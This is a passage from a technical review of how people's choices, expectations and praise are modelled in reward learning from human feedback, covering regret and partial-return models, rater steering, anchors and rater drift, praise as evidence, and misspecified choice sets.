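This matters because the starting value is the baseline. Someone can care about where the van ends up without caring what was possible from where it began. That person judges by looking ahead, but not relative to a baseline. Suppose we value a van's position by what it has earned plus what it can still earn. One van starts at 48 and finishes at 45, while another starts and finishes at 40. Judged by regret, the second van did better, because it lost nothing and the first lost 3. A person who ignores the start would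 favour the first van because it finished higher. If we subtract 0.53 of the starting value, the average weight, the scores are 19.6 for the first van and 18.8 for the second. A person with that weight would therefore narrowly favour the first van, even though it did worse than it could have.

The delivery study is therefore better evidence that people look ahead than that they judge against the best possible behaviour. The half-weight could also be an average across people, some of whom allowed fully for the start while others ignored it.

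### Learning to drive from people's choices

Knox and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts choices slightly better also produces a better driver. They divided the choices at random into groups of different sizes, learned a reward function from each group, and worked out the best policy for that reward function. They then scored each policy with the true rewards, on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

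Calculating regret requires finding the best way to drive under each reward function the learner evaluates, which would take a long time to compute from scratch. The researchers instead approximated the best way to drive from a library of policies that suited 70 randomly generated reward functions. They left out any policy that was optimal for the true task, so that the library didn't contain the answer.

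The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model when the learner had groups of about 18 to 90 choices. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model's average score was still usually a little higher. The difference in scores was statistically significant for every group size except the smallest (p = 0.076). So on this task, using the regret model mainly reduced the number of choices the learner needed.

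That comparison includes extra data that the researchers collected solely to help the partial return model. With only the 1,437 choices from the first round, the partial return model's policy scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999. The two clips in each first-round pair contained the same number of moves before any ending, so adding a constant to the reward for every move changes both partial returns equally and leaves the predicted choices the same. A partial return learner therefore cannot tell from these choices whether moving costs money or earns it, and a van that earns money by moving has no reason to finish its delivery. The regret model avoids this ambiguity because adding the constant would change which route is optimal.

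The extra data included clips that ended early, which gave the learner some evidence about the penalty for a move. When the researchers removed only those clips, the score fell back to −12.7. A designer can get good results with partial return, but has to choose the right pairs for people to compare. Knox and colleagues also tried a model that counts the value at the end of a clip and ignores the value at the start. The regret model did as well or better for every group size, which suggests that accounting for the start is worthwhile even if people do it only partially.

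### A second task and the problem of the baseline

Results from a single map are limited evidence for a general claim about people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on another grid, where a spaceship has to reach Earth and the rewards are different. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether training could change how people choose, but they also included ten people whom they did not steer towards any model. Regret fitted these people's choices better than partial return fitted the choices of another group, even though the researchers had taught that group to use partial return.

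This is encouraging for the regret model, but the groups were small, the team overlapped with the original one, and the task was again a grid whose rewards the experimenters had taught participants. The paper also defines its comparisons as pairs of clips that start in the same state. If the pairs participants saw followed that definition, the starting values cancelled out. The result would then confirm that people look ahead, but would not show whether they allow for where a clip began.

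Teaching participants the rewards let the experimenters calculate the regret of each clip, which requires knowing what participants want. Real raters have their own goals, and a learning algorithm has to infer those goals and the model's other quantities from the same choices. The experiments show how people choose when they have accepted someone else's goal, which may be simpler and more consistent than their own.

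The calculations also use perfect play as the baseline, which participants could only estimate. If a participant judged by regret but was wrong about the best route, the analysis would count the resulting choice as evidence against the model. Regret's loss of 0.573 may therefore understate how well the general idea that people judge by regret describes them.

A rater may not have expected the best possible behaviour, and the delivery study didn't ask participants what they expected. It also couldn't test whether they judged the van against its usual driving, because the clips came from a list of possible three-move paths rather than from one learner with a history. If participants had any usual performance in mind, it may well have been their own, since they had just driven on the same map.

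### Choosing with mistaken beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop the assumption that people know how to play perfectly. They propose that a person scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = Σ + V(end)

Here V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, correct or not. The probability of a choice is again the logistic function of the difference in scores.

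In one example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. One clip takes it to the left edge of a grid, for a total reward of −1. The other brings it closer to the treasure, for a total reward of −2. Partial return always favours the first clip because its total reward is higher. Most people would presumably prefer the second, unless they believed that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right next to the treasure. People who want the same thing can therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about how the world works.

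Suppose a person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around and chooses the clip that goes left. A learning system that uses the regret model, with the true layout and the assumption that the person knows it, will infer that the left side itself carries a large reward, because that would make going left optimal. A system that uses bootstrapped return can explain the same choice by a high V at the left edge and leave the reward at the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy make a similar point about chess. People may often pick clips in which a player captures the opponent's queen, but only because they think the capture will help to win the game.

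They tested the idea with two simulated people on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but only one believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The learning system recovered the same reward function from both, even though they chose differently. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about eight times the size of the whole delivery dataset, for a grid a quarter as large. The two figures measure different kinds of success, but they suggest that a system needs much more data when it has to learn people's beliefs as well as their goals.

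If both clips end in the same state, V(end) cancels and the person's beliefs about what comes next no longer affect the comparison. Any allowance for where the agent began likewise cancels when the clips share a starting state. A researcher could use these two kinds of pairs to measure separately how much people look ahead and how much they allow for the starting state, instead of estimating both from one mixed set.

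Marklund and Van Roy did not test their model on people, but they point out that Christiano and colleagues, who assumed partial return, learned reward functions that included rewards people were anticipating. Their account also fits the weight of 0.94 on the ending value in the delivery study, but not the weight of −0.53 on the starting value, because bootstrapped return has no term for the starting value. They note that adding one would make regret in deterministic tasks a special case of their model.

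Other researchers have also used the idea that people look beyond the end of a clip without necessarily knowing optimal play. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models choices with the bootstrapped-return formula. *SP3O* proposes a model between partial return and regret, on the grounds that a person watching a clip can extrapolate from it to later states and actions. If people do this, their choices could depend on how the learner currently behaves, because a clip from a poor learner would suggest a poor continuation.

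### Good decisions and good luck

In the delivery task the van always goes where the driver sends it, so a good decision never has an unlucky result. Once chance plays a part, the formula with V*(start) and V*(end) no longer equals regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as a separate model, based on the *change in expected return*:

change in expected return = (Σ + V*(end)) − V*(start)

This measures how much better or worse off the agent is after the clip than it could have expected at the start, including the effect of luck. Regret leaves luck out because it compares each action's average result with that of the best available action.

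A gamble adapted from a proof by Knox and colleagues illustrates the difference. An agent can play safe and earn 0, or gamble with an equal chance of winning 8 or losing 10. The episode then ends. The gamble is worth −1 on average, so the best decision is to play safe, and V*(start) is 0.

| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gambles and wins | +8 | +8 | 1 |
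| Gambles and loses | −10 | −10 | 1 |

A rater who judges outcomes will almost certainly prefer the winning gamble to the safe choice. Under the regret model, the rater prefers the winning gamble only 27% of the time, and is indifferent between a winning gamble and a losing one because both reflect the same decision.

If the prize rises from 8 to 12, the gamble is worth +1 on average and becomes the right decision, so its regret falls to 0 and the regret of playing safe rises to 1. A rater who judges outcomes still ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last. That ranking shows which results the rater likes, but not whether the rater thinks the gamble is worth taking.

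The delivery and spaceship tasks can't show which model better predicts people's choices, because their results don't depend on chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery grid. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random. Entering is a good decision when the destination is far away and a bad one when it is near, but a good decision can still leave the van in a worse place. The task can separate the two models, but the researchers used it mainly to test whether rewording the question changes people's choices, with ten people for each wording. A strong test would need many more people, and pairs in which the better decision has the worse result.

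## Changing how people judge: information, training and wording

A designer who doesn't know which baseline raters use can try to give them one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with the delivery game. In the 2026 version of their paper, they describe three ways to steer people towards a preference model: showing them the figures the model uses, training them to apply it, and rewording the question.

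### Three ways to steer a choice

In the first experiment, one group of 39 participants saw each clip's partial return next to it, labelled as a score. Another group of 43 saw each clip's regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and the two figures used to calculate it, which were the best score possible from the start and the best score still possible after the van's moves. A control group of 42 saw only the clips. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the figures. All three groups had seen them while learning to drive the van, so the groups differed in which figures, if any, they could see when they chose.

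The second experiment had ten people per group. The researchers taught one group to calculate partial return and another to calculate the highest final score the van could still reach. Both groups practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on 12 of them, and then judged 50 new pairs without feedback. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" but asked each trained group directly for the figure it had learned to calculate, so the results show the combined effect of training and wording.

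The third experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage choices based on partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage choices based on regret.

Two follow-up experiments repeated the training and the rewording in other settings. In one, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips of the spaceship game. In the other, people judged clips from the delivery map with tunnels. The table gives the share of choices that matched the target model's ranking of the two clips.

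| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
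| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing people the figures had a large effect for both models. Training in the same game changed about 11 of each person's 50 choices when the target was partial return, but only about 3 when it was regret. Rewording the question changed about 5 choices for partial return and had no detectable effect for regret. People in the control groups already agreed with regret more often than with partial return, so agreement with regret had less room to increase.

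The groups in the training and wording experiments were small, and the statistical tests treated each choice as independent, though each person made dozens. The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the main wording experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the lessons on regret may have helped people understand the game itself.

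Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that if a group had simply learned the rewards better, its choices should have fitted both models best. Instead, each trained group ranked first only under the model it was trained on. However, the group trained on regret ranked ahead of the control group under both models, so better understanding of the rewards may still explain part of its gain.

Training on regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. The researchers suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired people out. Participants trained on regret reported more difficulty focusing than those trained on partial return, but their average answer was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult". They also felt less able to work out the figure they had learned (4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0), which may be the simpler explanation.

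The training and wording experiments provide little evidence about baselines. Both clips in each pair started in the same place, so the researchers left the value of the starting state out of the lessons on regret. The display experiment included clips with different starting points, but the program did the subtraction for the participants.

### Does the system learn a better reward?

The researchers also learned reward functions from the choices and checked how often these led to near-optimal driving. Showing people either figure helped at almost every dataset size. Training them on regret also helped, but training them on partial return led to poor driving, even though they had followed the rule fairly well. This was probably because, as Knox and colleagues had found on the same map, partial return cannot determine the penalty for a move without suitable clips that end early. When the researchers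 added 50 artificial choices involving such clips, near-optimal driving became more common. People can therefore follow a model and still leave the reward ambiguous, depending on which pairs they judge.

When people trained in one game and were tested in the other, the rewards learned from their feedback improved for both models. This is surprising for the regret model, since training hadn't changed how often people agreed with it. The researchers compared performance curves without a statistical test, and each group had ten people, so the improvements could be due to chance.

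Both new questions led to better rewards on the ordinary delivery map. With tunnels, the question about decision-making helped only with larger datasets. The other question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to encourage choices based on the change in expected return, and it led to better rewards under that model. But it also unintentionally made people's choices fit regret significantly better. The researchers had chosen the wording for the main experiment by voting among themselves. A designer would do better to test several versions on a small group of raters first.

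Displaying the figures is impractical because calculating them requires the reward function the designer is trying to learn. Training is feasible if the designer has a practice task with known rewards, although it roughly doubled the length of the study. Rewording takes almost no effort but has smaller and less predictable effects.

### Whose preferences are they?

One objection is that a designer who tells raters how to choose will learn the designer's own preferences instead of the raters'. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. On this view, steering raters is like asking someone to give a distance in miles instead of kilometres. The number changes, but anyone who knows the unit can recover the same distance.

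The reply works for the delivery game, but the experiments didn't test raters with goals of their own. Participants were also asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. Those trained on partial return gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret, so many in the partial-return group were presumably choosing clips they didn't think were better. That does no harm if the learning algorithm assumes the same rule, but it would mislead anyone who later treated the choices as sincere opinions.

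How much the objection matters depends on why the designer is asking people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters may apply the designer's own standards to cases the designer has no time for, provide evidence about a fact or about public opinion, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. Steering is harmless in the first role, since raters are supposed to answer as the designer would. When raters provide evidence, steering is useful if it makes their reports easier to interpret and harmful if it suggests the answer. It is hardest to justify when raters are supposed to decide for themselves.

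Coyne also points out that a question's wording can imply a role for raters. Raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" are standing in for the designer, while those asked whether a system should be able to produce an output are being invited to decide that themselves. A question about "better decision-making" leaves unclear whose idea of a good decision counts.

Leaving raters alone doesn't guarantee that they will report a settled preference either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a judgement only when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. In one dataset they examined, people rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. For pairs of requests the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear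 reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the requests, since the researchers decided which were equivalent and there were only three such pairs.

If no wording is neutral, a designer can at least ask more than one question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of choices for different preference models. One set could show which outcomes people like, and another which decisions they approve of. With both sets, the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which kind of judgement counts.

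### Anchors and expectations

When people score one output at a time, a designer can also give them reference examples, such as a typical answer scored 3 and an excellent one scored 5. Without these anchors, even one person's scores may not mean the same thing each time. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who had rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's friendly reply, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They conclude that the person had no real opinion. The person may instead have had an opinion but no fixed scale, since a routine greeting could deserve full marks for being correct or very few for being unremarkable. Anchors would help only if this second explanation is right.

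Anchors at the two ends of a scale may not be enough, because in Parducci's theory a rating also depends on the performances in between. A designer who wants ratings in the middle of the scale to stay consistent needs anchors there too.

*Contrastive ESA* (2026) has raters score several translations of the same text at once, so each serves as a reference for the others. This makes differences between the translations easier to see. But the references change from one text to the next, so a score of 80 for one text may not mean the same as 80 for another.

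Anchors replace each rater's standard with the designer's, which is a drawback if the designer wanted to know what raters consider good. Anchors can also become outdated. If a system's ordinary answers are better than the best anchor, raters have to give them all the top score, and further improvement no longer changes the ratings.

A designer who can't control a rater's expectations could ask about them before showing the behaviour. For example, a rater might predict how far a robot will get, watch it, and then score it. This would help to distinguish judgements against an expected outcome from judgements against the learner's usual performance, and would show whether a low score followed a poor performance or a high expectation.

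There is little direct evidence on how such a question would affect the scores. The closest is from *Activating the Annotator* (2026), which tested the effect of drawing out raters' own experience as part of the task. The 60 people who did this gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for 44 people in a control group (p = 0.029). They also took longer, with a median session of 51 minutes instead of 44. The question was not about expectations, but the result suggests that an extra question can change the judgement it was meant to explain. Making a prediction could likewise give raters a baseline they would not otherwise have had. Asking only a random half of the raters would show whether this happens.

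### Order and model version

A rater's expectations can also come from the items they have just rated. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed more objective and got lower subjectivity scores than they would have otherwise. This is only one person's impression, but the paper cites similar order effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech.

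Showing each rater the items in a different random order prevents one system's outputs from always following another's. The previous item can still influence a rating, but random order spreads that influence across everything the designer wants to compare. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), in which two annotators labelled passages from research papers, makes a similar point about annotators who become stricter over time. When the order is random, their growing strictness affects all groups of passages alike, so comparisons between groups are safer than the absolute rates.

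A trainer who sees a learner's early and late attempts in shuffled order can't tell that the learner is improving, and so has no reason to praise a mediocre step as an advance. This helps if the designer wants to compare the attempts on one scale, but it is a problem if the learning algorithm needs judgements relative to the learner's current policy.

Hiding which model version produced an output similarly removes a source of expectation, because someone who knows that an answer comes from a new model may expect more of it. The case for hiding the version is plausible but rests mostly on reasoning. The dog-training experiment can't settle it, because its labels always matched the dogs' behaviour.

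Raters may also form expectations without a version label. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which studies how people correct labels suggested by an AI system, proposes that the first three suggestions out of ten shape people's beliefs about the quality of the rest. If early outputs have a similar effect, a rater who sees only one version will soon learn what to expect from it. Mixing versions would make this harder, though a distinctive style could still identify a version. Hiding the version also removes information that a teacher might reasonably use, such as whether a learner has already mastered the basics.

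### Repeating fixed items

A designer can check whether raters' standards have moved by showing them the same items again. The annotators of *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about influence and persuasion among teenagers, labelled 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others, and then the original 30 again without access to their earlier answers. A difference between the two rounds can't come from the texts, although people may repeat answers they remember.

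Raters can be consistent individually and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first. But agreement between raters on overall similarity was only 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

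A real change can also go undetected in a small set of repeats. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator labelled 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, done on a different day. The annotator kept 67 of 80 labels on repeated passages, changing two to "annoying" and none from "annoying" to another label. If the repeats were typical, a rise of 4.4 percentage points would change only three or four labels in 80, too few to distinguish reliably from chance.

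Working speed is a poor substitute for repeated items as a check on label quality. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied three people labelling tweets. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and they gave the same label to more tweets in a row, but the paper found that speed and quality changed independently.

If the score for a fixed answer drops from 7 to 5 over several months, the designer could add two points to all later scores. This assumes that raters became equally strict about everything. It also removes the effect of a rising baseline, so a designer whose algorithm needs feedback relative to the current policy should also keep the original scores.

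Discarding raters who contradict themselves can change the result. In the dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The discarded ratings may have been unreliable, but discarding them also removed many of the more lenient judgements. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores could come from how the researchers measured consistency, since a person who gives nearly everything 100 can hardly be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

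### Subtracting each rater's average

Some raters are stricter than others, and a common remedy is to subtract each person's average from their scores. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a model that shows what this does. They write the score that rater i gives item j on occasion t as

Y(i,j,t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i,j,t)

Here μ is the item's true value, β is an error that the item tends to cause in everyone, ρ is the rater's stable tendency, and σ is variation due to things like tiredness or distraction. A rater's average includes both ρ, which the designer wants to remove, and the average value of the items the rater happened to see.

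Suppose Ann rates three answers from an old model, worth 3, 4 and 5, and Ben rates three from a new model, worth 7, 8 and 9. Ann's scores are accurate, but Ben is one point too strict and gives 6, 7 and 8. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores leaves both with −1, 0 and 1. This corrects for Ben's strictness but also removes the new model's four-point lead.

The designer can avoid this by having Ann and Ben rate some of the same answers. If Ben scores them one point lower than Ann on average, adding a point to all his scores restores the correct gap. Giving each rater a random mix of answers from both models also helps, because both raters then score answers of similar average quality.

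When raters score enough of the same items, a statistical model can estimate differences between raters and between items together. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) did this for ratings in seven categories. In five of them, ratings varied much more between items than between raters. For sensitive content, the standard deviation was 1.50 for items and 0.31 for raters, so correcting for strict raters would have removed only a small part of the disagreement in that category.

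A low average can also reflect a sincere opinion. Someone who finds all of a chatbot's answers patronising will score them all low, and subtracting their average removes that complaint. In Coyne's terms, losing it matters more if raters represent the public than if they stand in for the designer.

Subtracting one fixed average per rater also doesn't correct for rising expectations if all raters expect more as a model improves. Subtracting a new average each month would remove that effect, but it would hide any real improvement from one month to the next.

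## Praise and criticism as a choice against an expected outcome

A designer can include a rater's expectations in the model that interprets the scores, instead of removing them from the scores. Jeon and colleagues do this for the simplest kind of feedback, in which a person either praises or criticises a robot.

### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues start from the observation that anyone who gives feedback could have done something else, so we can treat the feedback as a choice. Interpreting it takes three steps:

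1. The designer lists the options the person had. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running.
2. The designer maps each option to a behaviour of the robot, because a reward function can score behaviour but not words or button presses. Switching the robot off maps to what it had done so far, followed by standing still. Leaving it on maps to what it was about to do.
3. The designer assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose options that map to better behaviour.

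If ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c maps to, and r is the worth of a whole course of behaviour, the probability of choosing c is

P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best. At β = 0.5, each extra point of worth multiplies an option's odds against any other by about 1.65.

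Jeon and colleagues justify this rule by assuming that people's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. The exponential rule is the one that assumes nothing else about how people choose. But this argument takes the list of options as given.

For praise and criticism, there are two options. Praise maps to what the robot did, and criticism maps to what the person expected it to do. Putting these into the rule gives

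P(praise) = exp(β r(actual)) / [exp(β r(actual)) + exp(β r(expected))]

This is the logistic function of β × (r(actual) − r(expected)), so only the difference between the two outcomes matters.

Little direct evidence supports the formula. Jeon and colleagues cite only one study for the claim that people judge robots relative to their expectations. That study, a dog-training experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, didn't measure what participants expected. Jeon and colleagues' own tests involve demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, improved trajectories, hand-written reward functions and the off switch, but not praise or criticism.

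The formula predicts that praise and criticism are equally likely when a robot does exactly what the person expected. This looks wrong, because participants in Ho's longer experiment still praised the correct steps of a dog that had been perfect for seven days. The formula also has no option for silence and doesn't distinguish mild from strong praise.

Other researchers have kept the general approach without this account of praise. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) maps a rating only to the behaviour that the person rated. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the approach for demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that the approach often needs a huge or infinite list of options, such as every demonstration a person could have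 given. Praise involves only two options, the actual behaviour and the behaviour the person expected, but the designer can't see the expected one.

### What a robot can learn from praise

Suppose a robot considers it equally likely that its behaviour was worth 2 or 8. The person expected an outcome worth 5, and β is 0.5. If the behaviour was worth 8, the probability of praise is logistic(0.5 × 3) = 0.82. If it was worth 2, the probability is logistic(−0.5 × 3) = 0.18. After praise, the probability that the behaviour was worth 8 is therefore

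0.82 / (0.82 + 0.18) = 0.82

A person who expected only 0 would probably have praised either behaviour, with probability 0.98 for the good one and 0.73 for the poor one. Praise therefore raises the probability that the value is 8 only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.73) = 0.57.

| Worth of the expected outcome | Probability of 8 after praise | Probability of 8 after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
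| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Praise from someone who expected little is weak evidence, but criticism from them is strong evidence. The reverse is true for someone who expected a lot.

A robot that is wrong about what the person expected will be too confident or not confident enough, and the error is larger when the person rates more reliably. At β = 2, praise raises the probability of 8 to 0.998 if the person expected 5, but only to 0.505 if they expected 0.

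In these examples, the robot knows what the expected outcome was worth. In the full model, the expected outcome is a behaviour, and its worth depends on the reward function the robot is trying to learn. A wrong guess about the expected outcome can then change the strength of the robot's conclusion or even reverse it.

Suppose each step costs a robot 1 point, and each step on a rug costs w more. The robot considers w = 1 and w = 3 equally likely. It takes four steps to reach its goal, two of them on the rug, and the person praises it. With β still at 0.5, what the robot should conclude depends on the route the person expected:

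| Route the person expected | P(praise) if w = 1 | P(praise) if w = 3 | Probability of w = 3 after praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps, none on the rug | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Eight steps, two on the rug | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Four steps, all on the rug | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

If the person expected the robot to go round the rug, praise suggests that they don't mind it being walked on, but if they expected the robot to walk straight across, praise suggests that they do mind. In the middle row, the two routes differ only in length, so the robot learns nothing about the rug from praise.

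### When the expectation is unknown

A robot that doesn't know what the person expected can try to infer it along with the reward. In the first example, suppose the robot considers expectations of 0 and 5 equally likely. It then updates the probability of each of the four combinations of worth and expectation. Praise is evidence of both good behaviour and low expectations, so it raises the probability that the behaviour was worth 8 from 0.5 to 0.66, and the probability that the person expected 0 from 0.5 to 0.63.

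With only four combinations, the robot could eventually find the right one by repeating the behaviour, because each combination implies a different rate of praise. This stops working once worth and expectation can take any value. A praise rate of 82% fits someone who expected 5 and got an outcome worth 8, but also someone who expected 0 and got an outcome worth 3. If β is unknown too, the same rate fits a gap of 1.5 points between worth and expectation at β = 1. Repeating the behaviour gives a more precise estimate of the rate but does not separate these explanations.

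If a person has the same expectation for several behaviours, their praise rates show which behaviours are better and how the gaps between them compare. But if the expectation can differ for every behaviour, any reward function fits any pattern of praise, because some set of expectations will always explain it. Inferring rewards and expectations together therefore requires some restriction, for example that expectations change slowly or depend on the robot's last few attempts.

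Another solution is to include behaviours of known worth. Suppose the person praises a behaviour worth 0 about 8% of the time and one worth 10 about 92% of the time. Only β = 0.5 and an expectation of 5 fit both rates. The designer can then work out the worth of other behaviours, as long as the expectation stays the same.

Similar results exist for language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that preferences generally don't determine a unique reward function, but can if the designer knows the reward of one reference action. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) presents a method for learning both the average reward for an answer and how much that reward varies. It proves that preferences alone cannot determine both, but that labels showing whether an answer exceeds each of two fixed thresholds can. These thresholds serve the same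 purpose as the two behaviours of known worth. A person's private expectation is also a threshold, but the designer doesn't know where it is.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets people reject all the answers they see and gives rejection a reward of zero. An answer's reward then measures how far it is above or below what people find acceptable for that prompt, but not how demanding that standard is. If people accept almost anything for one prompt and are strict about another, an answer that scores +1 on the first could be worse than one that scores −1 on the second.

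A designer can also combine praise with other feedback. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats each piece of feedback as ruling out some reward functions, so that several pieces together leave fewer possibilities. Direct comparisons are useful because they reveal the difference in value between two behaviours without involving the expected outcome. For example, suppose comparisons show that behaviour B is worth 1 point more than behaviour A, and that the person praised A 82% of the time in January and B 62% of the time in March. If β was 0.5 throughout, A was 3 points above expectations in January and B was 1 point above them in March, so the person's expectations must have risen by 3 points.

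How people act around a robot may also reveal what they expect of it. Someone who keeps well away from a robot may expect it to be clumsy. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked people online to move an avatar past a virtual agent, and found that their moves revealed something about how they thought the agent worked. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) addresses the related problem of people writing a poor reward function because they are wrong about how the agent will respond to it. It uses questions to find out what they intended. Neither approach measures the expectation behind a particular piece of praise.

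### Assuming the wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

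They simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids containing lava. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake, comparing a robot that assumed the wrong options with one that assumed the right ones. The table shows how much each mistake reduced the return on average, where a negative number means the mistaken robot did better.

| Was the best option available to the person? | Options the robot assumed | Average loss |
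|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so most mistakes were harmless. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These can occur when the person's choice is the worst of all the options the robot considers. The robot then infers that the person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

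Freedman and colleagues also proved that the expected loss is zero if the person gives the same feedback whichever set of options they have, and if mistaking one set for another is as likely as the reverse mistake. Expectations will often break the first condition, since a person may praise a behaviour when they expected worse and criticise it when they expected better.

In the rug example, praise can cause the worst kind of mistake. Suppose the person dislikes the rug being walked on (w = 3) and expected the robot to walk straight across it, which is worth −16. The robot crosses only a corner, which is worth −10, so the person praises it. If the robot assumes that they expected it to go round the rug, it thinks they prefer crossing the corner, even though going round is worth more to them (−8). It concludes that w is probably 1 and will cross the rug more often.

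Freedman and colleagues left out cases in which the person chooses an option the robot thought impossible, because the robot would notice its mistake. The robot can't notice this mistake from criticism, because it learns that the person preferred the outcome they expected but doesn't see what that outcome was.

They suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. For praise, the closest equivalent is considering several possible expectations. If the robot thinks the person is equally likely to expect it to go round the rug or walk straight across, praise leaves the probability of w = 3 at 0.46, almost where it started, so the robot learns very little but avoids a confident mistake.

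The options may also include other kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it reveals something by that choice. In their simulations, a robot that took this into account learned more. But when the simulated person chose between kinds of feedback at random, the robot did worse if it assumed the choice was deliberate. A designer who treats silence as mild criticism takes a similar risk, because the person may just have looked away.

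### How accurate does the model have to be?

No designer will guess every expectation exactly, so it matters whether small mistakes in the guess cause only small errors in what the system learns. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this for demonstrations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They proved that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. The proof uses an artificial person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

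Their second result is more encouraging. They assume that the probabilities change smoothly with the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. In their experiments, which included a lunar landing game with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model also caused only small errors in the reward.

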